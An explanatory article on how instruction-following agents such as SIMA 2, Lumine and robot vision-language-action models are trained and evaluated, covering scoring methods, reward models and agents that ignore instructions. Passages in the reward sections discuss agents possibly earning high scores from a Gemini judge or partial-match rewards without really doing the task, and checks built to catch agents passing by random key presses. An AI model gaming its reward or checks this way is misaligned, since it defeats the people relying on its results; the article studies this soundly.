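Across the environments it had trained in, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. The gain was similar whether human raters or automatic checks judged success. SIMA 1 did worse in these tests than in its original evaluation because the team had made the scoring stricter. The human scores need some care because the players had to meet the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them.

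SIMA 2 was nearly as good as people at interacting with things and managing objects, but further behind in gathering resources and in combat. In Valheim, for example, the instruction "hunt a deer" is easier to understand than to carry out. The player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. If the deer runs, the player needs split-second decisions and some luck.

The team also tested whether these skills carried over to two games in which SIMA 2 had not practised. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game that became available in June 2024. The other was Minecraft, where the team used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo collection. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both games, and it completed 26 of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task, compared with two for SIMA 1. In ASKA, SIMA 1 had trouble applying the word "campfire" to a fire that looked different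 from those in its training. SIMA 2 looked around, wrote "That might be a campfire", and went to check. However, it learned some skills, such as putting out a campfire, only through further practice in the game.

For comparison, the team recruited people who had played video games but not Minecraft or ASKA, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules. On their first attempts, they completed about 19 per cent of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of 25 ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching what people can do when they first play such a game, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People's failures were more often due to running out of time, and the agent's to poor searching.

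The comparison also leaves out how quickly people learn, which is one of their main strengths. The team counted only first attempts because players learned the game's rules and layout within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 had an advantage in Minecraft because Gemini's pretraining gave it knowledge of the game that a newcomer might lack, so the newer ASKA is probably the fairer test.

Other demonstrations show that much of SIMA 2's language ability comes from Gemini. SIMA 2 followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese although its gameplay data were all in English, and it interpreted an axe emoji next to a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. The SIMA Team presents these as individual examples, without success rates. Hill and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale when BERT connected "locomotive" with "train". The added training was also necessary, since Gemini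 models without it rarely completed the game tasks.

### Gemini Pro as SIMA 2's instructor

The developers chose a small Gemini model because a larger one would respond too slowly for live play. They also tested pairing SIMA 2 with the larger Gemini Pro, which watches recent video at regular intervals, decides what to do next and writes an instruction for SIMA 2. Gemini Pro also writes a summary to read the next time, so it can keep track of a task for longer than SIMA 2's short memory allows.

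In the main demonstration, Gemini Pro and SIMA 2 received a diagram of how to build a campfire. Gemini Pro worked out the steps, and SIMA 2 gathered the materials, opened the building menu and placed the fire.

This again separates the planner from the policy, but without IGOR's fixed list of subtasks. Gemini Pro can write any sentence, such as "fill the bucket, but not from the drinking barrel", and SIMA 2 can at least try to follow it. SIMA 2 still depends on Gemini Pro to pass on the whole request.

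### Lumine's cheaper source of instructions

*Lumine* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), published a month before the SIMA 2 paper, describes an agent for Genshin Impact, a large 3D adventure game. Lumine also turns pictures into text that represents key presses. Every 200 milliseconds, it receives a new frame and writes three numbers for the mouse, followed by six groups of keys, each lasting 33 milliseconds. With one such line of text, the agent turns the view to the right, sprints towards a treasure chest and presses F to open it.

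The two recipes differ mainly in where the language comes from:

| | SIMA 2 | Lumine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Gemini Flash-Lite | Qwen2-VL-7B |
| Training worlds | Seven commercial games, three research environments | Genshin Impact |
| Instructions | Later descriptions, Setter–Solver play, set tasks, labels by Gemini | Later labels by people, extended by a classifier and GPT-4.1 |
| Reasoning examples | Written by Gemini Pro | Written by people for 15 hours of play |
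| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No |

ByteDance's researchers thought that paying people to describe all the gameplay they needed would be too expensive, so they first trained Lumine on 1,731 hours of recordings that mostly had no instructions, mixed with images and text from the web. This taught the model to move, fight and use menus. They kept stretches in which players wandered or made odd choices, because these show how to recover from unusual situations.

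The second stage connected these abilities with instructions. People marked when each of 38 kinds of activity began and ended in 165 hours of play. A smaller model learned from these marks and labelled the rest of the recordings. The researchers then looked for points where one activity changed to another, took about four seconds of play around each, and had GPT-4.1 write varied instructions to match. GPT-4.1 also discarded examples whose labels did not match the pictures. The process produced 200 hours of instruction data.

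All of these instructions were added after the play, so, like SIMA 2's later descriptions, they did not cause the player's actions. But choosing moments when the player changes activity partly makes up for this. When a player who has been picking flowers turns towards a distant tower, the recent pictures and actions are a poor guide to the next keys, and the instruction can supply the information they lack. The researchers chose these moments because Lumine, after the first stage, tended to carry on with whatever was nearby.

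In the third stage, people annotated 15 hours of play with short first-person thoughts, about one every three seconds. Lumine learned to write such thoughts and act on them in place of an instruction. It could then finish the first act of the game's story in 56 minutes, compared with 53 for expert players and 78 for newcomers. This run tests independent play more than following instructions, because Lumine was told only to complete the main story, and its own thoughts soon replaced that instruction.

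The second-stage model provides better evidence on following instructions. On simple tasks, most of which take less than ten seconds, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in each of four categories: collecting things, fighting, talking to characters and solving puzzles. The first-stage model already did well at collecting with very little instruction data, so some of the second-stage model's success may come from previously learned behaviour that happened to suit the request.

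Detailed instructions improved the results in several difficult cases. Lumine succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts when told only to collect an object floating in the air, and in every attempt when also told to climb the stone pillar on the right and look left from the top. For an object on water, explaining how to freeze the surface raised success only from zero to 20 per cent. Lumine made only five attempts per instruction, but changes this large suggest that it used at least some of the added words.

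Lumine still ignored parts of some requests. When told to defeat three slimes, it might kill two and walk away, and it did not always pick the flower on the side specified. A larger share of its errors, nearly half, came from misunderstanding the picture, including failing to spot small objects.

### The best instructable agents in 2026

*3A-VLA* (2026), from Tencent and Zhejiang University, reports a newer agent of this type. During training, the model has to predict not only key presses but also a few keywords that summarise the instruction and a coarse map of people, vehicles, cover and items in the picture. Other pretrained models generate the correct keywords and maps. The agent doesn't produce either when it plays, but learning to predict them is meant to focus it on what matters.

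A further component compares the internal representations of the keywords and the map, and decides how much each recording should count. For a batch of B recordings, the part of the training loss that concerns actions is

(1/B) × Σ wᵢLᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the penalty for failing to predict the key presses in recording i, and the weights wᵢ average 1. The aim is to give more weight to recordings in which the instruction clearly relates to the scene. But nothing in the formula directly checks that relation. The component can also lower the loss by giving less weight to any recording that is hard to predict, although another term discourages it from relying on just a few. Some of the hard recordings may be ones in which the instruction told the player to do something unusual, and those are especially valuable for learning to obey.

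In a test of more than 800 Minecraft tasks, 3A-VLA completed 33.5 per cent of those that involved moving and handling things, 35.4 per cent of combat tasks and 34.8 per cent of menu tasks. OpenHA, the closest competitor, scored between 30.1 and 32.5 per cent. The margins of error overlap, so 3A-VLA's lead is uncertain. Both did much better than STEVE-1, an older and smaller agent that scored 8 per cent or less.

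The figures for 3A-VLA, SIMA 2 and Lumine are not directly comparable. 3A-VLA had trained on about 50 hours of Minecraft play, while SIMA 2 attempted a different set of Minecraft tasks without having practised in the game. Lumine's figures come from Genshin Impact. The results suggest that the best of these agents can follow many short instructions in games they have trained on, but often fail on harder tasks or in unfamiliar worlds. SIMA 2 also struggles with very long tasks.

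The strongest general-purpose models have completed much longer tasks by working with text. The Minecraft run is one example. Another is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which, according to Tom's Hardware, completed the Orc starting area in World of Warcraft in October 2026 without using screenshots. These agents can take time to think. In the Minecraft run, according to Infobae, programs were running only about 40 per cent of the time, and the agents spent the rest reading results and deciding what to do. Lumine's developers, by contrast, had to make its responses 25 times faster so that its first key presses came about a tenth of a second after each frame.

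Google was still presenting its SIMA 2 agent at the 2026 Game Developers Conference, according to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*. Few players have been able to instruct it themselves, because Google DeepMind announced it as a limited research preview, with early access for a small group of academics and game developers.

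## How to judge whether an instruction was carried out

A counterfactual test can show whether an agent's behaviour depends on its instruction, but the experimenter also has to decide what the instruction means. Ordinary requests leave much of this open. "Put out the campfire" does not specify how soon, with whose water, or whether the player will want the fire again at dusk. An agent can satisfy one reasonable reading and fail another, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which reading the experimenter used for scoring.

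### "Walk forward"

The PC game AI Says makes this problem its main challenge. Duck Milk Studios, an independent Swedish developer, plans to release it on 3 November 2026. Bannier writes in *‘AI Says’ choose your words carefully* that the player guides a human test subject past spikes, platforms and hydraulic hammers using only typed or spoken instructions. The player can see the hazards, but the AI that controls the character cannot. If the player says "walk forward" without saying where to stop, the character may walk under a hammer or off the edge of a platform.

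The instruction can be judged by its literal wording, by the result the player intended, or by limits that the player took for granted. Suppose the player wants the character to reach a platform on the far side of the room and assumes that it will avoid getting killed:

| What the character does | Literal wording | Intended result | Unstated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one step and stops | Met | Not met | Met |
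| Walks on until a hammer hits it | Met | Not met | Broken |
| Walks to the platform and stops | Met | Met | Met |
| Runs and jumps to the platform | Not met | Met | Met |

Most players would be happy with the last outcome, although the character didn't walk. They would be unhappy with the second, although it did.

More detailed instructions help only up to a point. AI Says gives better grades for fewer prompts, and players can try to describe a whole route in a single prompt. Bannier points out that each added direction gives the AI another chance to interpret the wording differently.

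In a driving game by the Korean team Easy Fox, the player sits in the passenger seat and tells a younger sister how to drive. According to HeadTopics' *妹に運転を教える*, a short summary of a Japanese games article, she does exactly what the player says and doesn't adjust on her own to reach the goal or avoid an accident. The player therefore has to specify distances and steering angles.

She can also misread what the player says. NOWnews' *AI遊戲《教妹妹開車》大爆紅！營運每天要燒萬元 開發商被迫貸款* reports that a surge of players exhausted the team's quota for Google's Gemini model. The team sent more of the work to a backup model from OpenAI, which led to misread instructions. A crash could therefore happen because she took an instruction too literally or because she misread it. The player needs to add the missing stopping point in the first case and reword the instruction in the second.

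### When an agent should ask

A person in the driving seat would often ask "how far?". Whether a question is worthwhile depends on the likely cost of guessing wrong. Let p be the probability that the agent's best reading is the right one, L the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose two fires are burning and the agent is 80 per cent sure that the player means the nearer one. If a fire put out by mistake takes ten seconds to relight, guessing wastes two seconds on average, so the agent should not ask a question that takes three. If the wrong fire is keeping wolves away and losing it would delay the player by five minutes, guessing wastes a minute on average, and the agent should ask.

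An agent doesn't need to ask about an instruction just because its wording is ambiguous, since two readings may call for the same action. The agent may also be able to find out which reading is right by looking around, or by taking a few steps and stopping. However, the rule works badly when p is wrong. An agent that confidently takes "put out the campfire" to mean "set up a campfire" won't ask.

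SHRDLU could report that it did not know which pyramid the user meant. *SIMA 2* states that its agent can ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, but the paper's main tests measure whether the agent completes tasks, so they show little about whether it asks at the right times. Such tests may even discourage questions, because an automatic check cannot answer them and an agent that waits for a reply may run out of time.

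### How the SIMA Team scores an attempt

The SIMA Team uses three kinds of scoring, depending on what information a game makes available:

- **Game state.** In research environments and in its Minecraft tests, the team can read the simulator's own records. For "lift the cube", a program can check the cube's position. This method catches an agent that appears to have lifted the cube but has not, and it works even when the cube is off the screen.
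- **On-screen text.** Commercial games rarely expose their records. The team therefore writes programs that read pop-up messages and menus from the picture, and sometimes also check pixel colours or the agent's key presses. Such a program can run thousands of times at little cost, but it can detect only results that leave a recognisable sign.
- **Human raters.** For other tasks, five people independently watch a video of each attempt and judge whether it succeeded. They can assess a wider range of tasks, at a higher price.

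The team collects five ratings because raters disagree. If each rater were right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 94 per cent of the time. Extra raters help less when everyone makes the same mistake, for example because the camera was facing away at the crucial moment.

Since SIMA 1, the team has made the automatic checks stricter in three ways. One is that, for suitable tasks, the text that signals success now has to stay on the screen for several seconds. Before, an agent told to open the map could have passed by pressing keys at random until the map flashed up. Now it has to leave the map open, which is better evidence that it meant to open it.

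Some tasks also limit how much the agent may do after finishing, which catches an agent that does not recognise success. If the character puts out the campfire and immediately lights it again, a check that stops at the first success message will pass the agent, even though the player is left with a burning fire. An agent that stays still after finishing is also ready for another instruction.

The team greatly expanded its set of chained tasks too. The agent receives each instruction after completing the previous one and passes only if it completes them all. Such a test can reveal that it finished the first task in a way that made the second harder, such as by walking into a menu it cannot close. It is also much more demanding. If an agent completes each of four instructions 80 per cent of the time, and the results are independent, it completes the whole chain only 41 per cent of the time.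 (The human players in the comparison received all the steps at once, with directions to do them in order, so their task was slightly different.)

These additions bring the scoring closer to what a player would want, but they still leave out most of the limits a player doesn't state. For example, an agent that puts out the campfire with the last of the drinking water and then stands still would pass unless someone also checked the water. An agent could also pass without using the instruction at all.

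### Grading an underspecified building

Construction is a useful test of unstated limits, because engineers have already written many of them down. Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026), in *MineCEraft*, wrote 723 building instructions for language-model agents in Minecraft. One asks for the concrete frame of a two-storey building, including stairs, with four blocks between floors. Many different buildings would satisfy this request, so the researchers do not compare the result with a single correct design. Programs check separate properties instead:

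- **Accuracy** covers material, shape and size. For an arch bridge, for instance, a program checks that the upper and lower surfaces curve.
- **Safety** covers floating blocks and the strength of the structure. Starting from the ground, a program follows every chain of touching blocks, and the building fails if any block is left over.
- **Planning** covers wasted work and the order of construction. The program uses a log of the agent's actions to check, for example, that it placed the columns before the roof.

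The strength test uses a physics simulation to find the highest stress anywhere in the building, σ_max. It compares this with σ_ref, the highest stress in a good design by a person for the same task:

stability score = min(1, σ_ref / σ_max)

One instruction asked for a flat roof on exactly five columns, arranged to make it as stable as possible. A language model put the central column against another column, so the load was uneven. The structure would have fully passed a check that only counted columns, but its peak stress was about 140 megapascals, compared with 60 for an even arrangement. Scored against the even arrangement, it would get about 0.43.

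| Property | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 84.5% | 92.7% | 70.4% | 97.8% |
| Shape | 55.8% | 53.4% | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| Size | 68.1% | 77.0% | 52.8% | 91.7% |
| No floating blocks | 85.0% | 68.3% | 92.0% | 98.3% |
| Structural stability | 57.1% | 50.7% | 42.7% | 93.9% |
| Efficiency | 56.2% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 95.6% |
| Order of construction | 96.3% | 68.6% | 78.2% | 90.0% |

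The scores vary widely by property. GPT-5 mini usually chose the right material but got the shape right only about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the human builders on order of construction but scored far below them on shape. All three models date from 2025, so stronger ones may do better. Lee and colleagues also offer a 25-task version for human testing, so the human scores may be based on far fewer tasks.

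Separate scores make it easier to see what went wrong, but someone still has to choose the limits. A Minecraft block can hang in the air without support, which could be a serious error to an engineer but harmless decoration to a player who wants a pretty bridge and may not care about stress. The prompt in MineCEraft casts the model as a construction engineer, which gives it some reason to build as though real gravity applied.

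The agents in MineCEraft cannot resolve such doubts by asking, because the benchmark does not assume that they can speak. But some tasks let the user revise the request after seeing the result, for example by changing the number of rooms. The agent then has to alter the existing building, and a program checks it again.

### Turning a judgement into a reward

A program that grades an attempt can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. But a person has to write the check, and a large game allows far more requests than anyone could cover. In a new game, somebody also has to think of suitable tasks. The SIMA Team tried giving both jobs to Gemini models, in a loop that it calls self-improvement:

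1. One Gemini model, the task setter, observes the game and writes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from its current position.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A separate Gemini model, the reward model, watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100. Its written scoring guide covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
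4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts. The task setter can also receive the results and choose more tasks that exercise weak skills.

The researchers adjusted the scoring guide until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of recorded attempts, using only a small set of recordings. Such comparisons show which of two attempts people prefer, but they do not by themselves establish that a score of 50 or more means success.

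The team tried the method in ASKA, a game SIMA 2 had not practised. It first replaced the task setter with a fixed list so that it could measure improvement on the same tasks throughout. The list included gathering berries, approaching a rain collector, opening the menu of a workshop hut and extinguishing a campfire. At first SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated rounds of practice and training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

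This is an impressive gain for an agent that received no new human recordings, but the Gemini reward model produced all of these scores, including those for human players. SIMA 2 could have learned to do things that the reward model scores highly without getting better at the tasks. The comparison with people also depends on the scoring guide, because a player who put out the fire and then wandered around might lose points for unnecessary actions.

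A second experiment in ASKA provides a more independent check. This time the task setter chose the tasks and was told to focus on skills that help a player advance. SIMA 2 had struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, so the task setter gave it extra practice with the menu, which it eventually learned to use. The researchers then instructed the trained agent by hand. Within an hour, it built a shelter and got much further through the game's sequence of tools and buildings than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2.

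An agent cannot build a shelter in ASKA just by looking convincing to Gemini, so the result is good evidence that the loop taught real skills. The result does not confirm the scores from the fixed list, because those came from a different round of training. The people giving the instructions may also have helped the agent by choosing a good next step.

The team also used the reward model in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that produces a playable scene from a description. These worlds have no ordinary game records to check. After practising in city scenes, SIMA 2 often gained 25 points or more on the training tasks and improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. These figures again come from the reward model alone.

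### Reward for doing half the task

Earlier attempts to reward agents for following instructions had a weakness that could apply here. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, examined language reward shaping, in which a network compares an agent's behaviour with a written instruction and adds a reward when the two match. The extra reward is meant to help in games where the ordinary reward is rare. In theory, small rewards along the way can guide the agent to the goal, so it doesn't have to find it by chance.

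The researchers tested the method in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, using advice from players' forums as the instructions. Agents with the language reward learned more slowly than agents that had no language reward but received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn argue that earlier studies found a benefit because they compared the method with weak alternatives.

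The main problem is that the network also rewards partial matches. "Cut down the tree" names an action and an object. A character that cuts down a bush gets the action right, and one that stands beside the tree gets the object right. The network gives the whole comparison one score, which tends to be lower in these cases but not zero. Raising the threshold for a reward doesn't fully solve the problem, because a real success may also get a low score. The network can also miss the order of events, so pouring and then filling a bucket may earn almost as much as filling and then pouring.

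In principle, designers can add such rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Let Φ be the network's score for how well the behaviour matches the instruction in situation s with action a. Let γ be the discount, a number slightly below 1 by which each later reward counts for less. The extra reward at step t is

Fₜ = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / γ.

The agent is rewarded when its score rises and penalised when it falls. In the sum of discounted rewards, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The agent therefore cannot earn more in the long run by repeatedly approaching the tree and walking away. But this guarantee applies to the best behaviour once learning is complete, which an agent may take a very long time to find.

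A simplified calculation shows how partial matches can slow learning. Suppose an attempt either succeeds, with an average reward of G, or matches the instruction only partly, with an average reward of H. If the probability of success is P, the expected reward is

P × G + (1 − P) × H = H + P × (G − H).

The benefit of increasing P is therefore G − H. If success earns 1 and a partial match earns nothing, the benefit is 1. If a partial match earns 0.5, the benefit falls to 0.5, which halves the agent's incentive to improve. Huang and colleagues derive a similar result for actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their future reward.

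Partial matches are also much easier to find than full successes. In 100 attempts to put out a campfire, an untrained agent might succeed once and, in another 30, pour water on the ground or stand beside the fire with an empty bucket. If a success earns 1 point and a partial match earns 0.5, the partial matches earn 15 points in total and the success earns 1. Early training would then mostly reinforce behaviour that leaves the fire burning.

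### Whether newer judges avoid the problem

Gemini has some clear advantages over the networks of 2023. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn found that open-source image-text models handled cartoon-like pictures badly, so they had to build and train their own scorer. Gemini can take the whole attempt as input and apply written criteria, which should make it better at telling a tree from a bush or detecting that a bucket was empty.

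SIMA 2 already succeeded at some of the ASKA tasks, and the task setter picks tasks that seem achievable, so full successes should make up a larger share of its attempts from the beginning.

A scale from 0 to 100 still allows partial credit. If training uses the full score, an agent that carries an empty bucket to the fire might receive 40 points for a sensible but useless attempt. Using only whether the score reaches the pass mark would remove that reward, but an attempt that the judge wrongly scored at 55 would then count as a complete success.

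SIMA 2 learned in ASKA despite any such errors, but it might have learned faster from a stricter judge. Researchers could test this by training two copies of an agent on tasks whose results a program can read from the game state, rewarding one copy with Gemini's scores and the other with the program's verdicts. If the copy trained on Gemini's scores learned more slowly, they could look for partial matches among the attempts that Gemini rewarded and the program rejected.

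## Why agents ignore instructions

When the picture is enough to predict the player's next key press, imitation learning gives a network little reason to read the instruction, even if every recorded player obeyed. Researchers call the resulting reliance on the picture a visual shortcut. (An agent that understands a request and pursues another goal has a different fault.)

### A room with two doors

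Suppose a room in a game has a red door and a blue door. The player in the recorded clips always obeys the instruction, which is "open the red door" in 90 per cent of clips and "open the blue door" in the other 10 per cent. A policy that ignores the instruction and always opens the red door matches the player's action in 90 per cent of the clips. It also scores 90 per cent on any test with the same mix of instructions, but zero on a test where the instruction is always "open the blue door".

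The gain from reading the instruction, the conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | o), is the average, over the recordings, of

log₂ [ π(a | o, ℓ) / π(a | o) ],

where the two probabilities describe what the recorded players did, with and without knowledge of the instruction. In a "red" clip this is log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, because the scene already made the red door very likely. In a "blue" clip it is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits.

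The same quantity is also the amount by which the action reduces uncertainty about the instruction:

I(a; ℓ | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | o, a) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

H(ℓ | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who sees only the scene, and H(ℓ | o, a) is their uncertainty once they also see the action. The second term can't be negative, so the information the action gives about the instruction can't exceed H(ℓ | o). In the two-door example, the information equals this limit of 0.47 bits because the action completely reveals the instruction. If every clip asked for the red door, the limit would be zero.

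The 0.47 bits are also the most that the words can contribute over a whole clip, however long it is. Once the character has turned towards the red door, the picture shows where the player is heading, and the instruction adds almost nothing. If the network can see everything that has happened so far, the gains from the words at each step add up to no more than the uncertainty at the start. The network has many other things to learn from a clip of several hundred steps, such as how far to turn the view and when to press the key that opens the door, so training may improve the policy for a long time before the words make much difference.

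Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use this limit to explain why robot models ignore instructions. They start from Bayes' rule:

π(a | o, ℓ) = π(a | o) × p(ℓ | o, a) / p(ℓ | o)

The fraction is the probability of the instruction given the scene and the action, divided by its probability given the scene alone. For the blue door and the instruction "open the blue door", it is 1/0.1 = 10, which raises the probability of opening that door from 0.1 to 1. If a scene has only ever appeared with one instruction, both probabilities in the fraction are 1, and π(a | o, ℓ) equals π(a | o).

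Lian and colleagues go too far in concluding that a model trained on such scenes cannot learn to depend on the words. The limit shows that a network that uses the words and one that ignores them fit the recordings equally well, so other influences decide which one training produces. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot to put a cup on a target to its left or right. In the recordings, a green cup always went to the right and a purple cup to the left, so the colour gave the instruction away. When they reversed the pairing, a small model called SmolVLA still followed the instruction in 77.5 per cent of trials. It had already trained on other robot tasks, which probably taught it to use words.

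### Agents that never received an instruction

Researchers can find out how much a test depends on language by training a second agent without instructions and giving it the same test. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) used this method with SIMA 1. On a set of tasks in the space-exploration game No Man's Sky, SIMA 1 succeeded 34 per cent of the time, the agent without language 11 per cent and experienced human players 60 per cent. The agent without language also did far worse than SIMA 1 in every other environment tested.

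The large gap depended on careful test design. Abi Raad and colleagues point out that a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot suggests its own task, so they wanted scenes that allow many different actions, ideally with several instructions tried from the same starting state. In the research environments, an attempt often failed at once if the agent touched the wrong object. Some tests interrupted the agent with a second instruction to see whether it would switch. Human judges failed attempts if the agent did something irrelevant first, so an agent could not easily pass by wandering until it did the right thing.

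The 11 per cent is an estimate of how often an agent can pass these tests on habit alone. The agent without language was a separate network, so this figure does not measure how many of SIMA 1's own successes came from habit.

Lian and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison in robot simulators. One set of tests, RoboCasa, has a simulated humanoid robot carry out 24 tabletop tasks, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. The other, LIBERO, uses a simulated arm and has four parts. These were the success rates:

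| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first four rows, an agent can nearly always infer the task from the scene alone. But in LIBERO Goal, the same scene with bowls, a stove and a drawer may come with different instructions, such as "put the bowl in the drawer" or "put the bowl on the stove". LIBERO Goal has ten tasks, so 9.8 per cent is about what an agent would score by attempting the same task every time.

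The model trained with instructions scored 97.4 per cent on LIBERO Goal, which it could not have done without using them. Its near tie with the other model on LIBERO Object is therefore weak evidence that it ignores instructions. The tie does mean that a high score on LIBERO Object is almost no evidence that a model follows instructions.

Most controlled experiments on this problem use simulated robot arms. The models tested, like SIMA 2 and Lumine, are vision-language-action models that learn largely by imitation, so the argument about information also applies to game agents. The percentages do not carry over, because robot recordings often repeat one task in one fixed arrangement, while thousands of hours of gameplay are much more varied. But free play also creates a close link between scene and action.

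In a commercial game, the Lumine agent readily picked up objects, talked to characters and fought nearby enemies after its first stage of training, on play that mostly had no instructions. But it had trouble overcoming what *Lumine* calls its "behavioral inertia" to travel to a particular place. After a fight that unlocked a treasure chest, it tended to walk on, while the version trained on instructions turned the camera, found the chest and opened it.

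ByteDance's researchers also trained a version of Lumine on the instruction data alone, without the first stage. It was worse overall but slightly better at approaching and talking to characters. They think this is because players in the first-stage recordings often ran past characters without stopping, and Lumine learned to do the same.

### New arrangements of familiar objects

In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a counterfactual test on three trained robot models. Each model had to choose between a red object and a blue object, one above the other, and the instruction identified the target by position or by colour. The arrangements were new, but every object, place and necessary movement had appeared in training, so a failure was unlikely to mean that the robot could not make the movement. The table gives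 the share of attempts in which the simulated robot grasped the correct object. Random choice would give 50 per cent.

| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

An agent that ignores the instruction takes the top object equally often whatever the request, so its scores for "top" and "bottom" cannot add up to more than 100. The same applies to "red" and "blue". Being-H0.5's scores add up to 130 for the first pair and 140 for the second, so the instructions had some effect. But it usually grasped the upper object, including in many of the trials that called for the lower one, so it relied partly on a visual shortcut.

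GR00T-N1.6's success rates under the two instructions add up to 200 per cent for position and 10 per cent for colour. In the colour trials it took the wrong object nearly every time, under both instructions. If it had ignored the words and always taken the same object, it would have been right half the time, so the words must have controlled its movement. Xu and colleagues explain that the word "red" had been paired with a downward movement in training, so the arm still went down in the test, where the red object was on top.

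In another task, the robots were trained to pack a burger and then either fries or a drink. They succeeded in 40 to 75 per cent of attempts at these sequences. When Xu and colleagues asked for fries and then a drink, the success rates fell to between zero and 15 per cent, and the robots tended to reach for the burger first. Every training recording had begun with the burger, so the robots had never needed the instruction to choose their first movement.

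### Words that trigger a memorised movement

GR00T-N1.6's trouble with colours is the opposite of a visual shortcut. A game agent might have the same trouble if the bucket stood by the well every time a recorded player was told to fetch it. The network could then learn that "bucket" means running to the well, and it would run there even if the bucket lay next to the fire.

The mathematics is the mirror image of the two doors. Let s be the place where the requested object stands. The most that training can gain from looking for the object is

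I(a; s | ℓ) ≤ H(s | ℓ),

the uncertainty about its place for someone who knows only the instruction. If the bucket always stands by the well, this is zero.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined both failures in six robot models on simulated LIBERO tasks. They recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old place, where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, reached the right object in 42 of 200 attempts.

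Either shortcut could explain this, because the old place was familiar from both the scene and the instruction. So Zhang and colleagues also kept a training scene as it was and asked for a different object in it. In its own training scene, that object had stood somewhere else. The gripper could now go to three places:

- **The target of the scene's usual task.** The model is following the scene and disregarding the new request. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA did this.
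- **The place where the requested object stood in its own training scene.** The instruction has triggered a memorised movement. π0 and π0-FAST did this, and so did π0.5 in most attempts.
- **The requested object.** The model has combined the instruction with the picture.

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the arm's movement by two routes. It can affect how the network processes the picture, including which parts match the object's name, and the picture then guides the arm. It can also influence the arm directly. Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object and then blocked each route in turn. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the object in 29 of 200 attempts, compared with 64 when the direct route was blocked and none when the picture route was blocked. In the original scenes, the direct route was almost unnecessary, since the model reached the object in 199 of 200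 attempts without it. After the object was moved, the direct route pulled the arm back to the old place.

These findings look inconsistent with those of Gerigk and colleagues, who also tested π0.5. They trained it on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. In all of these trials, it attempted the task that matched the camera angle, whatever the instruction. The training data probably explains the difference. The model that Zhang and colleagues tested had trained on a wider set of LIBERO tasks, some of which share a scene, so it had needed the instructions to tell those tasks apart. The model that Gerigk and colleagues trained could identify each of its two tasks from the camera angle alone.

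How often an agent takes this shortcut also depends on the model. On the same two tasks, π0 followed the camera angle in 99 per cent of trials and SmolVLA in none, though SmolVLA completed only 10 per cent of the requests. When Gerigk and colleagues put other pretrained models inside SmolVLA, the one with the best general benchmark results, Qwen2.5-VL, often took the shortcut, so using a stronger pretrained model does not reliably prevent the problem.

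Agents can learn both shortcuts in games. Genshin Impact has the same map for every player, so an agent can do well by memorising where a shop is. This works until the target moves, for instance when a player drops an item somewhere unusual or an update rearranges a menu.

### Recordings that make the words necessary

The most direct remedy is to record different requests in the same scene, ideally in equal numbers. In the two-door example, equal numbers raise the most the words can contribute from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. With ten equally likely requests, the maximum is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits.

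The LIBERO Goal result suggests that this works, since the model trained with instructions learned to tell the tasks apart. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more ambiguous scenes, but they did not measure the gain by training one model with such scenes and another without them. They also note that re-recording large robot datasets would be expensive. Game developers have an advantage because they can reload a saved state and have a Setter ask for something else.

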